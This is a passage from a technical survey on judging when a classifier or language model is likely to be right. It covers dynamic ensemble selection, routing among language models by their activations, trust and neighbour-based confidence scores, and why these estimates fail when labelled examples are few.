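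On the same 30 datasets, META-DES.Oracle had an average rank of 2.73 among 11 dynamic methods, where 1 would mean ranking first on every dataset. DES-RRC was second at 4.40, although it has no trained predictor. One statistical test showed no significant difference between the two, but a pairwise test favoured META-DES.Oracle, which was more accurate than DES-RRC on 24 datasets and less accurate on four.

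The improvement over the original META-DES was statistically significant but small, averaging about 0.7 percentage points across the 30 datasets. Half of that comes from a single dataset, Monk2, where accuracy rose from 83.3% to 94.5%. Adding all the new meta-features without the search brought no significant improvement. Cruz and colleagues also found no significant difference between META-DES.Oracle and a support vector machine, a single classifier that can draw curved boundaries. For these datasets, training one stronger classifier worked about as well as estimating the competence of a hundred weak ones.

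### Choosing among models from different hospitals

Cruz and colleagues deliberately trained weak classifiers for those experiments, so the pools were artificial. Pools of different specialists arise naturally when several organisations train models on data they can't share, which is the setting of *FedDES* (Mueller and Street, 2026). Each organisation, or client, trains its own classifiers and sends them to all the others. A hospital, for example, can then use another organisation's model for kinds of patients it rarely treats.

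Each client runs the whole pool on its own labelled examples and uses the results to build a graph whose nodes are examples and classifiers. The graph links each example to the five examples in every class that have the most similar outputs from the pool, and to a few classifiers that did well on those examples. In choosing these classifiers, a correct answer counts for more where most of the pool is wrong. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each example's description using information from the nodes linked to it.

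As in META-DES, the network is trained to predict whether each classifier is right on each example. But it has a separate output for each classifier, so it can learn a particular model's strengths and not just a general rule about records. Classifiers that score above 0.5 vote, weighted by their scores. If none does, the whole pool votes with equal weights, so the system still answers.

Mueller and Street first tested FedDES on small photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among 20 simulated clients. It was more accurate than the client's own model in all six versions of the test, by 1.9 to 5.9 percentage points. In the most uneven version, an equal vote of all 20 models was only 44.5% accurate, compared with 85.7% for FedDES. The network mostly favoured models from clients that had many examples of the photograph's true class.

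They also used records from intensive care units in 50 hospitals, with three models from each hospital and therefore a pool of 150. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

| Prediction | FedDES | Hospital's own models | Equal vote of all 150 | Hospitals where FedDES beat their own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 71.9% | 64.4% | 62.8% | 86% |
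| Circulatory shock | 65.7% | 61.1% | 60.1% | 70% |

FedDES also had a higher average than six other methods for learning across clients. Mueller and Street did not run META-DES or KNORA on the same pool, so their results show that selecting models for each patient helps, but not that the selection requires a graph network.

### Predicting a language model's errors from activations

A system that chooses among language models has to decide before any of them has answered, because running them all would take a lot of compute. It therefore can't use output profiles or votes. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing the question.

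Varshney and colleagues use a model they call the encoder to read the question. They take its activations at the question's last word or word fragment, compress them, and feed them to a small neural network that outputs each candidate's probability of being correct. They train this network on benchmark questions for which they know which candidates were right. The encoder doesn't have to be one of the candidates, so an openly available model can be used to assess candidates whose internals are secret.

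On a pool of 11 large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the predictions had an average AUC of 0.856, so a question the candidate got right received a higher probability than one it got wrong about 86% of the time. The best predictor that used only the text of the question had an AUC of 0.804. Sending each question to the candidate with the highest predicted probability raised accuracy from 65.4%, for the best single model, to about 76%. A perfect selector would have reached 89.3%, so this routing closed 45.6% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect selector. It closed 20.4% of the gap on a pool of 20 small models and 17.3% on a pool of nine models of mixed sizes.

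On the mixed pool, the AUC was the highest of the three, at 0.882, yet routing gained only 1.2 percentage points. All nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions in that pool and all nine were wrong on 12.8%. A predictor can get a high AUC largely by recognising these easy and hard questions. Recognising them doesn't help it choose between models, though it would be more useful for deciding when to abstain.

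A model's activations may well carry more information about the question's difficulty than about that model's particular weaknesses. An encoder from the Qwen family predicted the errors of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with an AUC of 0.862, while gpt-oss-120b's own activations gave 0.804. One would expect gpt-oss-120b's own activations to predict its errors better if the signal came mainly from weaknesses specific to that model.

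### The predictor is also a classifier

All these trained predictors are themselves classifiers, because they label each pair of a classifier and an input "right" or "wrong". They can therefore have the problem they were meant to solve, which is being accurate on average but unreliable on the query.

Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018), in *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, measured how accurately META-DES predicts competence, using pools of ten perceptrons. Accuracy ranged from 97.5% on a breast cancer dataset to 73.2% on a diabetes dataset and 68.9% on a liver dataset. In the main META-DES experiment, the best single perceptron classified 73.6% of the diabetes dataset correctly, so always labelling that perceptron competent would have been about as accurate as using the predictor.

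Across 11 datasets, the predictor's accuracy correlated at 0.88 with the whole system's accuracy. Part of that correlation must arise because some datasets are easier for both, but the system clearly depends on the predictor. The predictor also depends on its training data: when Cruz and colleagues trained it on one dataset and used it on another, its accuracy on the liver data fell to 52.9%.

The activation-based predictor has a similar weakness. When Varshney and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of expert-level questions that they had removed from the training data, the AUC was only 0.637, and the router's accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 44.3% when the training data included that benchmark. A milder change, from science questions to the humanities and social sciences, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The predictor outputs a probability in both cases, so its output alone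 doesn't show which kind of change has occurred.

A system could trust the predictor only when it was right on enough of the query's neighbours. This check is local accuracy computed for the predictor instead of the base classifier, so with seven neighbours it has the same wide margin of error that made a trained predictor attractive.

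## Scores for judging a single classifier without a pool

Many systems have only one classifier, so they can only decide whether to believe its answer. Local accuracy still works here, but output profiles and vote margins need a pool. The classifier's confidence, which is the largest probability it gives to any class, requires no reference set or extra computation, so another score is worth using only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better. Most of the studies below measure this separation with the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

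There is a theoretical reason why confidence can be hard to beat. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat the decision to accept an answer as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then gives the best possible score:

best score at x = (density of inputs at x among right answers) / (density of inputs at x among wrong answers)

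Among all scores that reject a given share of right answers, competence accepts the fewest wrong ones, and any score that ranks inputs in the same order does equally well. Confidence ranks them in that order if it equals competence on every input. This condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which only concerns groups of inputs. When confidence doesn't meet it, other scores can do better, and some of them take just as little compute. Heng and Soh found that the gap between the two highest class scores, taken before the softmax, generally worked better than confidence.

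### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score based on where the labelled examples lie:

1. For each class, measure how far each training example is from its tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class. Discard a chosen share of the examples with the largest distances, since these may be outliers.
2. For a query, find the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and to the nearest remaining example of any other class. Then compute

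trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

In the seven-neighbour example, with distances from 1 to 7, the nearest example labelled 1 is at distance 1 and the nearest labelled 0 is at distance 3. If step 1 discards none of the seven, the answer 1 has a trust score of 3 and the answer 0 has a score of 1/3. If step 1 discards the two nearest examples as outliers, the nearest example labelled 1 is then at distance 4, and the score for the answer 1 falls to 3/4.

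A score above 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered examples would give the same answer. The score therefore compares the classifier with a simpler one, without using the classifier's record of right and wrong answers. Classifier B answers 0 and gets a score of 1/3, although it is right on six of the seven neighbours. Near a class boundary, a classifier with a well-placed decision boundary can get low trust scores on the queries that a vote of the neighbours gets wrong.

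Jiang and colleagues proved that, given enough training examples, a low enough score means that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, which always gives the most probable label, and a high enough score means that they agree. The proof assumes that the examples of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, that the dense part of each class has a fairly regular edge, and that the share of noise is smaller than the share that the filter removes. It also assumes that if a query is closer to the dense part of one class than to that of another by a clear margin, the closer class is the more probable label. With a margin of 20% and no sampling error, "low" is below 0.8 and "high" is above 1.25, and the theorem doesn't cover scores in between.

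The last assumption accounts for much of the guarantee, because it comes close to assuming that the nearest class is the right one. The guarantee also concerns only the most probable label, which may still be wrong.

In experiments on five small tabular datasets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, the trust score identified both right and wrong answers more precisely than confidence did. Its advantage shrank as Jiang and colleagues trained a digit-reading network for longer. It brought little or no improvement on larger image datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They describe the result on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, as essentially negative. They measured distances between images using the network's internal features, and the choice of layer made little difference.

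### Learning how much the neighbours should count

The trust score uses only the nearest example of each class and doesn't use the classifier's probabilities. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed ratio with a trained function called NeighborAgg. For each class, it finds the K nearest training examples and converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). A small neural network takes these similarities and the classifier's probability for each class, and outputs its own probability for each class. The score is the network's probability for the class the classifier chose.

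This small network learns from separate labelled examples to predict the true label, so it is a second classifier. When it gives another class a higher probability than the first classifier's answer, a system could return that class instead of just distrusting the first answer.

Xiong and colleagues report these AUCs, among others:

| Data and classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
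|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters, random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Landsat satellite data, neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Credit card default, neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |
| MNIST | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

The trust score's advantage on tabular data was much less consistent here than in the original experiments. It beat confidence in only three of nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Two of those three involved logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can probably capture many patterns that logistic regression misses. NeighborAgg beat both scores in all nine.

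Temperature scaling provides some of the improvement without using neighbours. It divides the class scores by a constant before the softmax, which can change which inputs have the highest confidence when there are more than two classes. For a neural network on the letters data, it raised the AUC of confidence from 0.907 to 0.938, while NeighborAgg reached 0.950.

On seven tabular datasets, NeighborAgg did better using both the neighbours and the classifier's probability than using either alone. On the Landsat data, it learned to give the classifier's probability less weight for classes where it gave the neighbours more (the correlation was −0.90). This suggests that combining the two helped because each made up for weaknesses in the other.

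### Density and local fit

The first section mentioned a proposal to check both that a query is close to the training data and that the model is accurate nearby. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, call these the density principle and the local fit principle. Suppose a diagnostic model was trained on thousands of patients aged 20 to 70. The ten examples nearest to a 95-year-old may all be 70-year-olds whom it diagnosed correctly. The query would then pass the local fit check but fail the density check.

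The trust score implements neither principle fully. It doesn't use the model's record. Because it is a ratio, distances of 300 and 100 give the same score as distances of 3 and 1. For a query very far from all the data, the two distances are nearly equal and the score approaches 1, as it does for a familiar query midway between two classes.

Heng and Soh's Δ-KNN score uses the record directly. In its simplest form, with one neighbour of each kind,

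Δ-KNN = log(distance to the nearest example it got wrong) − log(distance to the nearest example it got right)

Classifier A is right on the nearest neighbour and first wrong on the sixth, so its score is log 6, or 1.79. D, which always answers 1, is first wrong on the third and scores 1.10. The trust score is 3 for both because they give the same answer. Heng and Soh proved that Δ-KNN approaches the best possible ranking as both right and wrong examples grow in number. In practice, wrong examples may be scarce, because a modern network can get nearly all its training examples right.

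Errors on training examples are a weak basis for any local fit check, as they were for local accuracy. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* applied both principles to weather forecasts for 11 Australian sites. One check flagged a forecast when its most important input was outside the range seen in the nine weeks of training data. The forecasts it flagged, about 0.5% of the total, had larger errors than average at almost every site, and about twice the average at one. Another check flagged a forecast when the model had done badly on the three nearest training examples. The errors on those forecasts ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 times the average across sites, so at some sites the flagged forecasts were apparently better than the rest.

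It is also possible to cover both principles without looking up any neighbours. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, estimate how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of data. The direct way to find out is the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the training examples, allowing repeats, retrains the model, and does this many times. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), avoids the retraining:

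1. For each training example, compute the gradient of the model's error, which shows how that example pulls on the model's parameters.
2. Compute the curvature of the total error, which shows how firmly the data hold the parameters in place.
3. Draw a new dataset, and use the gradients and the curvature to estimate where retraining on it would have moved the parameters.
4. Make the prediction with the moved parameters.
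5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and measure how widely the predictions spread.

For a large training set, Schulam and Saria showed that

(RUE score)² ≈ sum of (error on the example)² × (its similarity to the query) over all training examples

Two inputs count as similar if the same changes to the parameters would affect both predictions, so the measure of similarity comes from the model and nobody has to choose a distance. Errors on similar examples raise the score, which follows the local fit principle. The curvature approximates the density principle, because a prediction moves little if it depends on parameters that the data tightly constrain. An older method, the Laplace approximation, uses the curvature but not the errors, so it reflects density but not local fit.

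RUE measures how much retraining would change a prediction, so it can be low even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a model predicts the average of 100 numbers, which typically differ from that average by 2. Every example then has a similarity of 1/100², so the squared score is 100 × 4 / 10,000 = 0.04, and the score is 0.2. The next number will still typically differ from the prediction by about 2. Similarly, if a million examples have a curved class boundary and the classifier can only draw a straight line, retraining would hardly move the line, so RUE would be low even where the classifier is wrong.

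Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight datasets where the task was to predict a number, not a class. On most of them, it detected large errors better than the Laplace approximation and a plain density estimate, although on power-plant data every method had an AUC below 0.56. The basic algorithm needs a table whose number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. A network with 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards, would need more than 100 trillion entries. Approximations exist, but Schulam and Saria left testing them to later work.

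### Competence within a tolerance

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, use a broader definition of competence:

competence of f at x = P( error of f at x < δ )

The user chooses the measure of error and the tolerance δ. If a right answer counts as an error of 0, a wrong answer counts as 1, and δ lies between them, this is the usual probability of being right. Their estimate, the ALICE score, combines three factors:

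ALICE = P(x is in distribution) × sum over classes c of P(c | x) × (1 if the error would be below δ with c as the true label, otherwise 0)

ALICE estimates the first factor by comparing the query's internal features with those of the training examples. It then trains a logistic regression on the same features to estimate the class probabilities. It computes the last factor directly from the original classifier's output.

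Suppose a query has a 0.9 probability of being in distribution, and the logistic regression gives probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. If the classifier answers "cat", its ALICE score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the user only needs the true class to be among the classifier's top two, and these are cat and dog, the score is 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.81.

The formula treats every answer on an unfamiliar input as wrong. This is cautious, but it would have been far too pessimistic for the slightly brightened photographs used by Guérin and colleagues, because the network still labelled most of them correctly.

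Rajendran and LeVine measured how well each score ranked competent predictions above incompetent ones, using average precision, for which a perfect ranking scores 1:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Trust score | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on digits, barely trained | 12% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Small network on digits, well trained | 90% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Large network on CIFAR-100, overtrained | 28% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
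| Large network on CIFAR-100, well trained | 50% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

ALICE was far better than confidence on badly trained models but hardly better on well-trained ones. The comparison also favoured ALICE because it is the only one of the three scores that uses the table's error measure and the tolerance. That error measure depends on the probability that the model gives to the true label. When error meant a wrong answer instead, the trust score did about as well as ALICE on most of the digit models, including a barely trained network on which confidence scored only 0.18.

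Rajendran and LeVine also tried ALICE without the tolerance factor. The class probabilities then add up to 1, so the score is just the probability that the input is in distribution. On the well-trained CIFAR-100 network, average precision fell from 0.98 to 0.09. Density alone is therefore a poor guide to which familiar inputs a network gets right. Density was useful for a different task, picking out images of house numbers mixed in equal parts with the photographs that a network was trained to classify. On that task, ALICE scored 0.97, the trust score 0.83 and confidence 0.82.

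### What neighbours add on modern networks

On well-trained modern networks, confidence usually beats the trust score. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores on networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tested five networks under 77 altered conditions each, including blur, noise, drawings and unusually hard photographs. The trust score's AUC matched or beat confidence's in 17 of the 385 cases. On another measure, based on error rates at different levels of coverage, the trust score matched or beat confidence in 130 cases.

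Their explanation is that a network trained to separate classes already encodes which class an input is closest to, and confidence reflects this, so a distance that measures the same thing adds little. Comparing the query with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

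Their own method, CANARY, looks for what confidence leaves out. It removes the 512 directions in which the network's features vary most, because these mainly separate the classes. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the query to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training examples of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the confidence into percentiles and combines them, with 70% to 95% of the weight on confidence. The average AUCs for three of the networks were:

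| Network | Confidence | Trust score | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8073 | 0.8406 |

CANARY's AUC matched or beat that of confidence in 379 of the 385 cases and was never more than 0.0002 lower. Most of its gains were small, but they were larger where confidence worked less well. Shin and Kim confirmed this with two versions of the same network that differed only in their final training. CANARY gained 0.42 percentage points on the version where confidence worked less well and 0.08 on the other. The same pattern may explain why the trust score beat confidence on CIFAR-10 in Xiong and colleagues' tests, where confidence had an AUC of only 0.837. CANARY cannot detect an altered input that looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

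Adding a distance to confidence can also make it worse. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy. Confidence had an AUC of 0.923, and the distance to the centre of the predicted class had an AUC of 0.822. Gogulapati then used logistic regression to combine the distance with confidence and entropy, which is closely related to confidence and measures how spread out the probabilities are. The combination had an AUC of 0.881, lower than confidence alone. There were 8 errors among the 5,000 answers ranked highest by confidence and 34 among the 5,000 ranked highest by the combination. These figures come from a single training run, and the distance was cruder than the trust score, which Gogulapati did not test.

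A likely reason, which Gogulapati suggests but did not test, is that most confidence values are close to 1. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 may matter a lot for judging which answer is safer, but it is only about a hundredth of the standard deviation of confidence on these images, so ordinary variation in the distance easily outweighs it. CANARY's percentiles spread these values out, which may be part of why its combination rarely does harm.

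Work on language models also tends to combine neighbours with confidence. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trains a predictor on whether the model was right on the most similar reference questions and on existing uncertainty scores, which can include the confidence the model states in words. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) replaces the softmax with a function that combines matches to correctly predicted training examples, distance from the training data, and distance from the decision boundary. Heng and Soh tested their scores on image and language tasks in which the inputs had changed since training. They report that scores based on the distances to examples the model got right and examples it got wrong, alone or added to the model's own scores, consistently beat existing methods. This result is more favourable to neighbours than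 Shin and Kim's, but the distances also differ, because the trust score does not distinguish examples the model got right from examples it got wrong.

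## Why the estimates fail when labelled examples are few

Local accuracy, the KNORA rules and many of the other scores depend on a few labelled examples near the query, usually seven. Much of the research also uses small datasets, such as the standard Sonar dataset, which has 208 examples with 60 features each. In the META-DES experiments, Cruz and colleagues kept a quarter of each dataset as the reference set, or 52 examples for Sonar. With so few examples, a competence estimate can go wrong for several unrelated reasons.

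### What seven neighbours can show

Suppose a classifier labels all seven neighbours correctly, so its estimated local accuracy is 100%. A classifier that is right only 65% of the time in this region would still do this about once in twenty tries. A perfect record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that accuracy in the region is above about 65%. With six of the seven correct, that lower bound drops to 48%. A classifier would have to label 29 out of 29 neighbours correctly to show, with the same confidence, that its accuracy exceeds 90%.

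Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number of neighbours needed for a chosen margin of error ε. For K independent examples,

P( local accuracy is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Kε²)

Keeping the risk of an estimation error above 10 percentage points to 5% requires K = 185 neighbours, and a 5-point margin requires 738. The inequality is cautious because it holds for any true accuracy. A common approximation gives about 96 neighbours for the 10-point margin, but this is still nearly twice the whole reference set for Sonar. The calculation also assumes that the classifier is as accurate around the neighbours as on the query, which becomes less plausible as K grows.

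### Searching a hundred classifiers for the best record

Luck matters more when a system picks the classifier with the best record from a large pool. If 100 classifiers are each 60% accurate in a region and err independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets all seven neighbours right.

Suppose that one of the hundred is really 90% accurate there. It gets all seven right in 48% of cases, but on average almost three of the others do too. If the system breaks ties at random, it chooses the good classifier only about one time in six. The classifier it chooses nearly always has a measured local accuracy of 100% but is right on only 65% of such queries.

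A system can correct for searching among 100 classifiers by dividing the permitted 5% risk equally among them. Seven correct answers out of seven then show only that a classifier's accuracy is above 34%, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 415 neighbours instead of 185. If the classifiers tend to make the same errors, it is less likely that one of them will have a good record by luck, but choosing among them also improves accuracy less.

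### Neighbours that are far away

Nearest neighbours are not necessarily near. If the 52 reference examples are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square that holds seven of them needs sides 37% as long. In general,

side of the neighbourhood = (7/52)^(1/number of features)

With 60 features, the neighbourhood spans 97% of each feature's range. Halving its width would require 52 × 2^60 examples, or about 60 billion billion.

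Distances also become harder to tell apart as the number of features grows. The distance between two random points typically differs from its average by 48% in a square, but by only about 8% in a 60-dimensional cube, so the nearest example is not much closer than the rest. Liu and Zhang give this as one reason dynamic selection can rely on spurious neighbours. The effect is usually weaker in real data than in evenly spread points, because features depend on one another and the examples vary in fewer directions than there are features.

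### Rare classes and wrong labels

If 5% of examples belong to a rare class, a reference set of 52 contains two or three of them. If those examples are spread evenly among the rest, 70% of seven-example neighbourhoods contain none, and a classifier that always gives the common label is right on every example in those neighbourhoods. KNORA-B keeps every class represented as it shrinks the neighbourhood, but it cannot restore a class that was missing from the start. Using a larger neighbourhood helps only a little, because a classifier that is right on all three rare examples in the reference set may still recognise little more than 37% of that class.

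Wrong labels have a similar effect. If 5% of the reference labels are wrong, 30% of seven-example neighbourhoods contain at least one of them. Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2011) examined such cases in *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter*. They ran KNORA-Eliminate with ten perceptrons and seven neighbours on Banana, an artificial dataset with two features and two curved classes. Some of the queries it got wrong were well inside their own class but had one stray example of the other class among their neighbours.

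Eliminate looks for classifiers that are right on every neighbour, including the stray one. A classifier that gives the stray example its recorded label has probably overfitted its boundary to accidents in the training data, and is then likely to be wrong on the query. Eliminate wrongly favours such a classifier whether the stray example is mislabelled or is a true member of the other class that happens to lie there.

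Cruz and colleagues concluded that neighbourhood quality limits dynamic selection. As evidence, they compared Eliminate's accuracy with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. On six of nine datasets, the two differed by less than 2.2 percentage points, but this may only mean that those datasets are equally hard for both methods. On Vehicle, Eliminate beat the nearest-neighbour classifier by almost nine points, so poor neighbourhoods do not strictly limit its accuracy.

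### Using the same examples for training and reference

When labels are scarce, researchers may be tempted to judge classifiers on the same examples they used to train them, which makes a classifier that has memorised those examples look competent everywhere.

A separate reference set avoids this problem but leaves fewer examples for training. Liu and Zhang found that setting one aside clearly lowered the accuracy of the methods that needed it. They used out-of-fold predictions instead. They divided the data into five parts, trained the classifiers on four, recorded their predictions on the fifth, and repeated this until every example had a prediction. They then retrained the classifiers on all the data.

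Five-fold cross-validation lets every labelled example be used both to train the classifiers and to estimate their competence, without testing any classifier on an example it trained on. It requires five extra rounds of training. The recorded answers also come from classifiers trained on 80% of the data, so they only approximate the competence of the final classifiers.

### A limit that more data does not remove

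More labelled examples reduce all these problems, though sometimes very slowly. They do not remove a limit described by Barber and colleagues, who restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose that inputs vary continuously and a method predicts a range for some number. If the range must contain the true value 95% of the time at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, then its average length is infinite at almost every input. When the outcome is just "right" or "wrong", the equivalent is a method that nearly always leaves both possible.

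A guarantee that holds only on average is much weaker. A doctor's forecasts could be valid for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25, if those patients make up less than 5% of the total. Barber and colleagues therefore considered an intermediate guarantee of 95% validity within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get this is to make the forecasts valid for 99.5% of the whole population. Even if all the errors fell within one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this, and forecasts with 99.5% validity are usually too vague to be useful.

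Useful guarantees are possible if the groups are restricted in advance, for example to all inputs within some distance of a point. But such a guarantee holds on average over the neighbourhood, not for the specific query at its centre. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still describes the limits on guarantees for specific inputs as fundamental.

Collecting unlabelled examples does not help either. *Distribution-free inference for regression* shows that its lower bound on the length of an interval for the average outcome at an input stays the same even if the distribution of inputs is known exactly. Assuming smoothness helps, but much less when there are many features. Under the usual assumption, a known limit on how fast the average outcome can change between nearby inputs, the length shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)) for n examples and d features. Halving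 it takes 16 times as many examples with two features and nearly 5 billion billion times as many with 60. The degree of smoothness has to be assumed, because no method can learn it from the data and still guarantee the shorter intervals.

### Does dynamic selection help most on small datasets?

The META-DES paper contains some of the clearest apparent failures of local accuracy. The table shows accuracies on Sonar and on Liver Disorders, which has 345 examples and six features. The single best classifier is the one that is most accurate on held-out data, and it is used for every query.

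| Method | Liver Disorders | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Single best classifier | 65.38% | 78.21% |
| Vote of the whole pool | 62.76% | 76.66% |
| KNORA-Eliminate | 56.65% | 74.95% |
| OLA | 58.13% | 74.52% |
| META-DES | 70.08% | 80.55% |

Yet Cruz and colleagues present their results as support for a claim by Cavalin and colleagues that dynamic selection outperforms fixed methods when training data are scarce. META-DES, which trains a second classifier to predict which base classifiers are right, does fit that claim on Liver Disorders and Sonar, though tuning helped somewhat. Both datasets were among the 11 used to choose its settings, and among the only three on which the number of output profiles made a significant difference.

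The 30 datasets together only weakly support the claim that the estimates fail when labelled examples are few. META-DES beat the single best classifier by an average of 4.5 percentage points on the 13 datasets with fewer than 400 examples, and by 3.3 points on the larger ones. Without Glass, one of the small datasets, the average lead on small datasets falls to 3.7 points. The failures on Liver Disorders and Sonar are not typical of small datasets, because Eliminate beat the single best classifier on nine of the 13.

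The fixed methods' figures also have a problem. On Banana, the paper reports 95.21% for OLA and 94.75% for the perfect selector, which is impossible if both chose from the same pool on the same test examples. The figures for the vote of the whole pool match those in the earlier paper by Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren, including the standard deviations, on all seven datasets the papers share. They therefore seem to come from that earlier experiment, which used ten perceptrons instead of a hundred and divided the data differently. The figures for the single best classifier may come from it too. In that experiment, Eliminate scored 63.86% on Liver Disorders, slightly more than the vote's 62.76%.

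A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison between the dynamic methods. Davtalab, Cruz and Sabourin (2022), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection Using Fuzzy Hyperboxes*, divided the data in the same proportions as the META-DES paper and gave every method the same pool of 100 perceptrons:

| Method | Liver Disorders | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| KNORA-Eliminate | 68.16% | 78.08% |
| KNORA-Union | 68.91% | 77.31% |
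| OLA | 69.66% | 76.63% |
| META-DES | 68.74% | 80.00% |

The large failure on Liver Disorders is gone, and OLA does slightly better there than META-DES. On Sonar, META-DES leads OLA by 3.4 points, a difference of fewer than two of the 52 test examples. Union usually comes close to a vote of the whole pool, so choosing classifiers by local accuracy seems to have made little difference on these datasets.

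Whether selection appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Liu and Zhang tested pools of 40 decision trees on 42 datasets. On average, the best single tree was right on 79.74% of queries, Eliminate on 83.14%, and a plain average of all the trees on 84.00%. The order was the same on a dataset of only 100 examples, with 73.40%, 74.73% and 76.33%. Selection therefore appears to work on small datasets when Eliminate is compared with the best tree, but not when it is compared with the average.

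A small dataset produces weak classifiers, which leave more errors for a selector to correct, but it also provides a small reference set, which makes those errors harder to correct. Davtalab and colleagues isolated the second effect by training the pool on 1,000 examples and enlarging only the reference set, from 1,000 examples to 900,000. The accuracy of META-DES rose from 90.78% to 92.06% on artificial data and from 97.68% to 98.87% on sensor data. A vote of the whole pool doesn't use the reference set, so its accuracy would have stayed the same, and the advantage of selection over voting must have grown with the reference set.

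Selection can do well on a small dataset if the classifiers are weak in different places and the neighbours are informative. The Banana dataset meets both conditions because no straight line can follow its curved boundary and it has only two features. In the experiment by Davtalab and colleagues, OLA reached 91.48% on Banana with 250 reference examples, compared with 87.52% for Union. Sonar has 60 features and about a fifth as many reference examples, so its neighbours are probably much less informative about the query.

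### Larger or weighted neighbourhoods

The simplest remedy is to use more neighbours. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the typical chance error in local accuracy falls from 15 percentage points with seven neighbours to 7.6 with 28. On Banana, a neighbourhood of 28 is twice as wide as one of seven, so it may extend across the curved boundary. On Sonar, 28 neighbours are more than half the reference set, so local accuracy is close to overall accuracy. This may matter little, since even the seven nearest examples were hardly local.

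Weighting by distance keeps the estimate local but makes chance errors larger. The effective number of neighbours is

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If seven neighbours lie at distances 1 to 7, weighting each by 1/d, where d is its distance, gives an effective number of 4.4 neighbours. The weights exp(−d²) used in DES-RRC give 1.1.

### Shrinking local accuracy towards overall accuracy

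A better use of scarce labels is to combine a classifier's local record with its record on the whole reference set:

estimate = (correct neighbours + m × overall accuracy) / (K + m)

The constant m sets how many neighbours a classifier's overall record counts as. Suppose classifier E is right on all seven neighbours and on 60% of the reference set, while F is right on six neighbours and on 80% of the set. OLA chooses E. With m = 10, E's estimate is (7 + 6)/17 = 0.76 and F's is (6 + 8)/17 = 0.82, so F ranks higher because E's local advantage is too small to offset its weaker overall record.

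The right value of m depends on how much a classifier's accuracy really varies between regions. If its overall accuracy is p and its regional accuracy varies around p with standard deviation s, a common statistical model gives m = p(1 − p)/s² − 1. For p = 0.8 and s = 0.12, m is about 10. If accuracy hardly varies, m is very large and the method always chooses the classifier with the best overall record. If accuracy varies a lot, m is close to zero and the method reduces to OLA.

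Shrinking a local accuracy estimate towards the classifier's overall accuracy reduces the effect of lucky streaks, but it also hides real local failures. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time overall but only 20% of the time in some region. With seven neighbours from that region and m = 10, which gives the overall accuracy the weight of ten neighbours, the local estimate would average 0.61. That might be low enough for a system to choose another classifier, but a system with a low threshold for answering would still use this one's prediction.

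### Cleaning the reference set

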